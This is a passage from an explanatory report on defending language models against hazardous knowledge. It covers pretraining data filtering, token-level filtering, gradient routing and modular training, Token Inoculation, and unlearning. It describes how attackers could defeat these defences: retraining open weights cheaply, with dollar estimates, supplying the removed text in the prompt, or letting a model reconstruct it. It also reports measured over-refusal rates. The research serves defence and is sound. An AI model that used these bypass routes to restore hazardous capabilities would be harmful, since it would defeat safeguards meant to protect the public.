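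Finally, the developer trains a new model from scratch on the remaining documents, which is the expensive step. If the developer finds the forum post afterwards, it has to pay for pretraining again or try to remove the recipe from the finished model.

### Small error rates in a large corpus

If 0.1 percent of a corpus of 100 million documents is hazardous, the corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents. A filter that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless documents would leave 5,000 hazardous documents in the corpus and remove about 5 million harmless ones. Only about one in 54 of the removed documents would be hazardous.

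In general, if a share $h$ of $N$ documents is hazardous, and the filter catches a share $c$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{hazardous left} = Nh(1-c), \qquad \text{harmless lost} = N(1-h)f$$

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. These figures are invented, but they show the size of the trade-off:

| Filter | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
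|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 20,000 | about 500,000 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 5,000 | about 5 million |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 20% | 1,000 | about 20 million |
| Word list (98%, 8%), then classifier (97%, 5%) | about 4,900 | about 400,000 |

The last row shows why developers use two steps. Together, the word list and the classifier let through about as many hazardous documents as the 95 percent filter but remove less than a tenth as many harmless ones, and the classifier processes only about 8 million documents. This assumes the classifier does as well on flagged documents as on others. In practice it would probably do worse, because harmless pages full of suspicious words are hard to classify.

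A filter for hazardous biology mistakenly removes mostly documents about medicine, farming and ordinary microbiology, so losing 5 percent of a corpus could mean losing a large part of one subject. A filter also removes whatever its designers choose, and *Position* (2026) points out that the same method could be used to suppress information for other reasons.

A model may not recall every fact in the 5,000 hazardous documents that remain, because recall depends heavily on repetition. For example, it may no longer recall a fact that appeared on 1,000 pages before filtering and 50 afterwards. But filtering doesn't prevent recall if the remaining pages include a long, clear account that the developer repeats in training.

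Deduplication helps a filter with exact copies but not with paraphrases. Suppose 40 pages retell one report in different words, and the filter has an independent 95 percent chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches all 40 is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13 percent, so at least one will probably get through. If the pages were exact copies, the classifier would give them all the same score and remove all of them or none. Deduplication would reduce those copies to one, so a miss would do less harm and the model would be less likely to memorize the text verbatim. But it would leave the 40 retellings in place, and a model could still learn the facts from any that the filter missed.

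### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues made their stricter versions of WMDP to measure how such a filter affects a model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more high-quality and specialized material.

Another language model extracted the word list's roughly 6,000 terms from 24,453 biology papers that WMDP's makers had collected as examples of what a model should not know. The list flagged 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage and 9.36 percent in the final stage, or more than 30 million documents. The classifier's training set contained about 198,000 labelled documents. Running the classifier took about 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors.

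The study compared two filters. The "strong" filter discarded every document the word list flagged. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and approved nearly half, so the filter removed 4.96 percent at that stage. The name "weak" is a little misleading, because both filters treated the main stage identically and that stage supplied ten elevenths of the training text.

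The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the fill-in version of the biology test, where the unfiltered model scored 36.3 percent. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the robust multiple-choice version, but filtering was less effective there than circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up.

O'Brien and colleagues found no net loss of ability outside biology. In a plainer account of the work, they say the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, while some other general scores rose. They had expected more damage from discarding nearly a tenth of the data, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That may be true of general ability, but a model of this size knows little about specialized subjects such as veterinary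 medicine, so these tests might not show what a much larger model would lose.

They also measured tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore the missing knowledge. They trained the models on the same 24,453 papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. This was a severe test because WMDP's questions came from similar papers. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a little of this training. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles weakened circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

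Filtering works better for some kinds of unwanted output than for others. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other studies in which models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. They suggest this difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while rudeness or a willingness to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact.

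### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025, the month O'Brien and colleagues first released their paper, Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data from which they had tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

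They report that filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions by 33 percent "relative", from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The two figures agree once one allows for guessing. Random answers would score 25 percent, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 percentage points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points above it. The fall of 2.9 points is a third of 8.7:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

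Without correcting for guessing, accuracy fell by about 9 percent. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the 33 percent reduction is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. They also tried a range of thresholds and took the headline figure from one of them, so it may slightly overstate the reduction.

Neither model seems to have known much. By the same correction as before, the share of questions the model could answer without guessing fell from about 12 to 8 percent with filtering. Both models also scored well below what always picking the longest option would score on WMDP's biology questions. The experiment is decent evidence that filtering can remove some knowledge with little loss of general ability, since scores on the general tests didn't drop significantly at that threshold. But it is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a model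 that knew a lot. It also didn't measure any effect on nuclear knowledge, because WMDP has no nuclear questions.

Choosing a classifier turned out to be harder than expected. Chen and colleagues compared several on artificial documents, using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous) with recall $R$ (the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags):

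$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried using it as a second step after the smaller model. This two-step filter slightly raised the score for hazardous knowledge instead of lowering it. They suspect this happened because the artificial documents, which a language model had written in answer to test questions, were too unlike real web pages.

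F1 scores can also mislead because precision depends on how common hazardous documents are. On a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, the filter that catches 95 percent of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.95. On the corpus of 100 million documents, its precision is under 2 percent and its F1 score is about 0.04.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

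Filtering is most valuable to a developer that plans to publish a model's weights, because users can then remove other safeguards. OpenAI reported filtering the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues complained that month that no provider had described its filter, said how much data it removed or measured the effect on the model's abilities.

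OpenAI did publish a different kind of test, in which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and computer security (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they also let it browse the web. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

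This approach directly addresses what a determined user could do with the weights. But comparing finished models from different developers can't show how much of the result was due to filtering, since the models also differ in size, data and training. O'Brien has mentioned negative results on filtering from OpenAI but didn't say what OpenAI had tested. Those results are hard to reconcile with the two positive experiments.

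### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a comparison of the kind O'Brien and colleagues wanted. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

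The measures doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still solved about nine tenths as many as the version without them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3 percent and a rival open model from DeepSeek 85.7 percent. The filtered model therefore kept most of the improvement over K3.

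One likely reason is that Moonshot didn't train the model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned in pretraining. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security material from two later stages, mid-training, which follows the main pretraining run, and reinforcement learning, in which training software rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a late filter, and filtering the whole corpus might have had a larger effect.

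Another reason may be that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. Maier reports that Moonshot said the hacking ability had grown as a by-product of broad training. The understanding needed to repair a program is often enough to break it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the ability to repair programs.

Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That modest aim allows for a very capable model, as long as closed ones are ahead. In December, after Moonshot had released the weights, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an outside test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI called the model the first with open weights to match Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on the institute's new simulated company networks.

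Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on one small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. The difference is far too small to rank them. Neither model completed the hardest network, though two OpenAI models had, so Moonshot seems to have met its own standard. K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks. AISI didn't test the unfiltered version, so its results show that a filtered model can still be very good at hacking, but not how much difference the filter made. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and real ones would be harder to attack.

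### Filters in biological models

Some of the clearest evidence on size comes from models that don't process ordinary language. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot trains on words. Researchers can use such models to predict how a change to a protein will affect it. Developers of several biological models have filtered viral data out of the training set. Evo 2 trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open trained without a large set of viral proteins.

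In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained versions of each size with and without filtering, then checked how well each version ranked the effects of changes to proteins. They scored the rankings by correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

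On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. On other proteins, the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering therefore had more effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. In their own study, they trained only one model per setting and stopped well short of the usual training length for this design, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

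### Text supplied by the user

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary. Many chatbots can search the web, so a filter may make little difference when the missing material is easy to find.

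Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail even when given the summary. But no combination of defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues both trained a model further and gave it the text.

Companies that keep control of their weights have a reasonable reply to this. They could train a filtered model, put the sensitive documents in a separate database, and give access to it only to users they trust, such as vaccine researchers. They could then control access file by file, as with Los Alamos's chatbot Terrier.

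A model that can read a hundred papers, plan a project from them and answer questions for weeks gives much more help than the papers alone, even to somebody who already has them. GAO's tests, in which chatbots assembled public information in hours, also suggest this. Another reply, that such a person could simply read the documents and so gains little from the model, was therefore more convincing in 2025 than it is now.

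### Reconstructing what the filter removed

A model might also work out missing facts from the ones it has. If a developer removes every page that gives the displacement of the canal-boat engine, a model that has read the museum catalogue can still calculate it from the bore and stroke. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the catalogue too, or stop the model from learning the formula for the volume of a cylinder. The flywheel's weight can't be calculated this way, so a filter can keep it from the model by removing every mention of it.

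By this reasoning, filters should work best on arbitrary facts and worst on anything a good engineer or chemist could derive. Critics go further and argue that, as models get better at reasoning, a developer could stop them from reconstructing the filtered material only by removing so much science that the models became useless.

The protein study gives some evidence on the other side. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those families, and data on related families didn't make up for the loss. But when they trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed, it closed 63 percent of the gap with the original unfiltered model on viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one did not catch up.

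Neither this study nor Deep Ignorance settles whether current chatbots can reconstruct knowledge that was filtered out of their training data. This study used protein models, which don't reason in words, and Deep Ignorance tested a small model on multiple-choice questions, most of which ask for one fact. A proper test would need a strong model trained from scratch on filtered data, and questions that require several steps of inference. Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong enough, but its base model was not trained on data filtered this way.

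### The cost of relearning

Anyone who has a model's weights can also teach it what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered protein models on the missing viral sequences and measured how long the models took to match the unfiltered versions. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a common AI processor, at a computing cost of $47 to $79. This training used less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining.

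They also estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100, because one of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs would cost about $50 at current prices. That estimate is probably too low for a complete recovery, since the filtered models had not fully caught up with unfiltered ones after that training. But a run ten times as long would still cost only about $500, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps of training could almost certainly run thousands.

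The cost of restoring a protein model rose roughly in line with its size, from about $15 for one with 650 million parameters to between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. If that continued, restoring a model a thousand times larger than the 3-billion-parameter one would cost about $47,000 to $79,000. Most individuals couldn't afford this, but a company or a well-funded group could. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds over such a range, or whether it applies to chatbots.

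O'Brien and colleagues' main reply is that data may limit attackers more than computing time, which is cheap. Their test used thousands of papers that experts had already collected. They suggest, based on what WMDP cost to make, that gathering good training material could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, and that hazardous material would be harder to gather than harmless substitutes. They admit that nobody knows how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how well it works.

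How hard it is to find the removed documents elsewhere depends on the field. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate. A secret industrial process might have no public documents. For some subjects, the documents are public but scattered, and a developer's filter can create a risk by gathering them in one place. O’Brien and colleagues decided not to publish the documents their filter rejected, although these concerned only substitutes for hazardous knowledge. A developer that filters out actual hazardous knowledge has to secure the rejected documents or delete them.

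Developers might also use pretraining to make filtered-out knowledge harder for a model to relearn. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to be bad at a chosen subject while it learns everything else. In models with up to about a billion parameters, with medicine standing in for a hazardous subject, adding the method to a document filter increased the further training needed to restore the missing knowledge. The filter was still useful because, without it, ordinary training kept teaching the model the medicine that the method was meant to suppress. Whether the method would work on large models or hazardous subjects is still unknown.

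By autumn 2026, O'Brien had come to think the paper gave too favourable a picture and should have put more weight on how attackers could get around the filter, either by retraining a model or by supplying the missing text. In O'Brien's view, filtering stops a model from learning a subject but isn't enough on its own to make open weights safe. O'Brien worries that companies will advertise filtering as a complete solution, and has pointed out that headlines about Kimi K3.1 Pro left out the modest drop in its score.

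## Filtering parts of documents and making knowledge removable

O'Brien and colleagues' filter, like Anthropic's, kept or discarded whole documents. Suppose a 300-page history of a seaside town has one sentence that gives the amount of mustard in the sauce company's secret recipe. A document filter must discard the whole history or keep the sentence. A filter set to catch nearly all hazardous documents also discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

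A model can also learn from stray sentences that get through a filter. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that contained an occasional French phrase, and the model still picked up some basic French.

### Labelling single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. These models were too small to show hazardous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

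Rathi and Radford labelled medical tokens using the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into about 16,000 features, many of which respond to one recognizable subject. Language models described the features and picked out the medical ones. Rathi and Radford then discarded those with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Without this extension, they might have labelled only "catheter" in the phrase "insert the catheter".

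Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier reads each passage forwards and backwards, because the words after "virus" may show whether the passage is about an infection or a computer. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. Loss masking leaves them in the text but drops them from the quantity that training reduces:

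$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the sentence "The nurse showed him how to insert the catheter before lunch", the model isn't trained to predict "insert the catheter", but the phrase is still in its input when it predicts "before lunch", so it can learn a little about catheters from the words around them. Removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the phrase as input. The drawback is that the model trains on sentences with missing words.

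### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford's main result is that removal caused a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 in their largest model, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The slowdown is $C/C_0$, where $C$ is the computation the filtered model used and $C_0$ is their estimate of how much an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well.

Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. That is smaller than any model in their series, so the 7,000 probably comes from extrapolating a trend line, which makes the exact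 figure uncertain. But the slowdown grew steadily with model size for both kinds of filter.

The figure also doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times the computation to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford trained their largest models further on medical papers, the one with removal needed nearly nine times as much text as the document-filtered one to catch up with the unfiltered model. *DETER* repeated the comparison on models with up to about a billion parameters and found a factor of only about two. Its token-filtered model caught up after about 230,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. Some of that recovery may just be the model learning how medical papers are written, since the test measured how well it predicted them.

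The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering made correct written answers to health questions at least ten times rarer. Some replies were nonsense, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Others were fluent but false, so in those cases filtering had replaced recall with fabrication.

Filtering tokens instead of whole documents was meant to preserve more knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with 521 million parameters, filtering between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology than document filtering. In their largest models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no effect on more distant subjects. In *DETER*, however, the largest token-filtered model lost more than twice as much on biology questions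 as the document-filtered one. Under both filters, the loss on biology was about a third of the loss on medicine, so by that measure the token filter removed more of both subjects without separating them any better.

### Bad labels

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made token filtering much weaker. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove nearly all the medical text, but this also removes a lot of other text. A large enough model can still learn other subjects from the remaining text, though this filtering lowered performance in every area.

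The labels for training the classifier can be fairly crude. Rathi and Radford also tried giving every token the label of the document it came from, and the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. In another test, they trained larger classifiers on labels from much weaker ones. The larger token classifier outperformed the one that produced its labels, but the larger document classifier did not.

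All these filters remove text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that teaches it. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each training token contributed to a model's score on biology questions. Removing tokens according to these estimates raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing tokens at random. Random removal is a weak baseline, so this doesn't show that the software would do better than a good subject classifier.

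### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model trained without medical text might not recognize a medical question well enough to refuse it. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes backfired in a similar way.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. They trained chat versions of their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model with removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but refused ordinary requests hardly more often. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked badly: the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

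Their explanation is that a model can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words. Toxic text is mostly ordinary words used in a hostile way, so it doesn't stand out to a model trained without it. This would also fit the poor result for document filtering, since stray medical words in the remaining documents would have made medical questions less unfamiliar.

For the same reason, a developer couldn't easily train a filtered model to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology. The filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but did poorly at distinguishing those two fields.

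### Routing knowledge to one part of the network

Filtering produces a single model that lacks the subject, even for users who need it, such as a hospital or a vaccine laboratory. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could give the public a filtered model and train the missing subject back into a second copy for trusted users. Other researchers let the model learn the subject but try to store it in weights that the developer can delete.

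Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the basic method in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a set of numbers used to adjust every weight in the model. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these adjustments, depending on the text. Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories. When a story mentioned forests or trees, they directed the learning mainly to the added neurons, which they deleted after training.

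With complete labels, filtering was still the most robust method. But when the labels missed some forest stories, routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned to predict forest stories, they also help to predict the unlabelled ones, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. With filtering, any forest story the labels miss trains the whole network. In a separate experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal activity, and "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too.

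Routing made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep. The damage was larger when the researchers routed 20 common biology terms in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on specialized biology papers. The researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and tried to restore the biology by training on two of the papers. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on biology and 0.03 higher on web text, so the method had separated biology from ordinary text only slightly.

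Shilov and colleagues made the separation stricter. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only that part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. They trained the whole network on the remaining articles, which might contain some unlabelled biology. At any given level of general performance, the finished model had less knowledge of biology than one trained on filtered data. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, the same as for a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. The method needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

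They also measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text leaks into the rest of the network, using English stories and their Spanish translations, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. One model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without labels. After they deleted the reserved part, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of 0.7 percent. Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

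### One training run, several models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several subjects at once. The work came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. If $E_1$ is the general-purpose core of a layer and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules, the layer turns its input $h_{\text{in}}$ into

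$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Training software sets the other switches according to the label on each batch of text:

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus a random module in a fifth of batches | The same parts |
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core in about half of batches |
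| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | Core and all modules |

The random modules in the first row train the core to work whether or not a module is on. The second row is a compromise, because letting the core learn some virology improves the full model but makes the knowledge harder to remove. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler description, in which only the module learns from such text.

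After training, the developer can delete the virology module or keep it for a vetted laboratory. Four modules allow $2^4 = 16$ combinations from one training run, while filtering would need a separate run for each. Roland and colleagues mainly tested five of these combinations, the core alone and the core with one module at a time. They also tested all four modules together, and the model retained its virology performance.

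Each model's score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model had completed when it predicted the same text equally well. In a trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. A model that scores 0.61 is still far from ignorant of the topic. Much of what helps a model predict a story about one topic also appears in stories about others.

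On the four realistic subjects, an 800-million-parameter GRAM model nearly matched filtering. It also resisted relearning about as well when Roland and colleagues retrained it on roughly half a million tokens from a removed subject, though they expect that a larger retraining effort would partly restore the knowledge under either method. When they removed the labels from half the training data, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better).

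A simpler method did equally well in the main test. It trains one filtered model and then adds a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. The adapters interfered with one another when several were active, and the method did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. A developer who has good labels and needs only one subject at a time might prefer it.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. After removal, larger models were further behind ordinary models of the same size. But the researchers acknowledge in a shorter account that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A very large model with virology removed could therefore be better at virology than a small ordinary model.

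Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of leading models. Anthropic hasn't used it in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can do real tasks. They also didn't include the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that training could weaken the separation.

### Knowledge that is hard to separate

All these methods assume that hazardous knowledge is distinct enough to remove. The amount of mustard in the secret sauce is distinct enough, but much of what a cook needs to make the sauce, such as knowing that mustard helps oil and vinegar mix, is ordinary cooking knowledge. A developer could put this knowledge in the removable module, which would make the reduced model worse at cooking, or leave it in the core, where it would help anyone trying to work out the recipe. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability posed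 the same problem, because so much of it came from general programming skill.

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could handle such overlap better than filtering because it can remove a narrower set of abilities. They concede that removing one ability may unavoidably damage others that depend on the same knowledge.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, give some idea of which knowledge can be separated from the rest. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and gave each of its roughly 6 million articles its own combination of 100 neurons from a shared pool. Another 500 neurons were on for every article. To remove an article, they switched off its combination. The model then lost most facts that appeared only in that article, but kept facts that other articles also stated. It also kept some facts that appeared in no other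 article, because it could infer them, as could a model retrained without the article.

If restricted facts behave the same way, removing one of forty websites that had repeated a fact from a leaked report would probably not remove the fact, unless the developer had labelled all forty as one source.

### Token Inoculation

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, take the opposite approach and leave the hazardous knowledge in the model. They argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answer it should withhold. To apply their method, Token Inoculation, they trained existing models further on the biology papers that WMDP's makers had collected. They put a special marker before each sentence whose wording looked hazardous, which was about 40 percent of the sentences. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse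 them when it was absent. A company using the method would leave the marker out of its public service, so the model would refuse hazardous questions by default.

In a 14-billion-parameter model, Token Inoculation cut the score on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2 to 17.9 percent. This is below the 25 percent expected from guessing because a refusal earns no points. The average on broader tests, which included virology and general biology, fell from 79.7 to 74.2 percent. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP score to 1.9 percent but also cut the broader average to 47.9 percent. When the models had to write out their answers, the Token Inoculation model refused 88 percent of the hazardous questions. It also refused 30 percent of ordinary virology questions, which would still frustrate a medical student, compared with 48 percent for refusal training.

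Lee and colleagues tested their argument by varying how many of the marked answers in training were correct. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs).

Rathi and Radford's model refused medical questions better after losing its medical knowledge. This seems to contradict the result from Lee and colleagues, but the two groups set different tasks. Rathi and Radford wanted a model to refuse a whole field, and unfamiliar words are enough to signal when to do that. Lee and colleagues wanted a model to refuse some biology questions and answer others very like them, which is much harder for a model that lacks the knowledge to answer either kind.

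### Who holds the weights

Token Inoculation makes sense only for a company that keeps its model's weights private and controls what goes into the model. Lee and colleagues found that users gain nothing by typing the marker themselves, and that the model refuses slightly more often when they do. They did not try to defend against people who have the weights, because the weights still contain the hazardous knowledge.

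A developer can publish a filtered model, though anyone who downloads it can retrain it or supply the missing text. With GRAM, a company that keeps its weights private can leave every module in place and choose which ones to switch on for each customer. A user who gets past the reduced version's refusals still can't use a module that is switched off. This control is much coarser than Terrier's file-by-file control at Los Alamos, and the company still has to decide which customers to trust.

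A developer that publishes a GRAM model's weights would have to delete the hazardous modules first, because anyone with the full weights could turn those modules back on. It would also have to guard its own full copy against theft. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic mentioned modular training as a possibly promising way to make them safer. But if a developer found after release that some hazardous knowledge had leaked into the core, it could correct only its own copies.

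## Unlearning hazardous knowledge after training

Suppose the developer finds the forum post about the secret sauce only after pretraining, and the model has no removable module. The developer can still try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows specific knowledge. This requires two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should not know, such as a few hundred pages about the sauce. The retain set covers material the model should handle as well as before, such as ordinary encyclopedia articles.

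The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the ideal result of unlearning as a model that cannot show the unwanted behavior even if someone tries to extract the knowledge, asks in another language or trains the model a little further. The report adds that unlearning methods often fall short of this.

### Two goals

Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy and copyright. If a customer asks a company to delete her records, the company wants a model equivalent to one that never trained on them. Safety researchers usually start with a less exact forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this set is a sample of the kind of knowledge the researchers want to remove, and it need not match any particular training documents. Many safety unlearning methods aim only to stop the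 model from showing the knowledge when someone asks.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the difference precise. Let $Y$ be the year in which the lighthouse first shone, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about the year from the weights. If it is zero, someone who studied the weights by any method could guess the year no better than someone who had never seen them. A model that has merely stopped answering "1871" doesn't meet this standard. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. It would apply to the weight of the canal-boat engine's flywheel, but not to the engine's displacement, which anyone can calculate.

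### Raising the loss on the forget set

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss on a text instead of lowering it. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, so that the software minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

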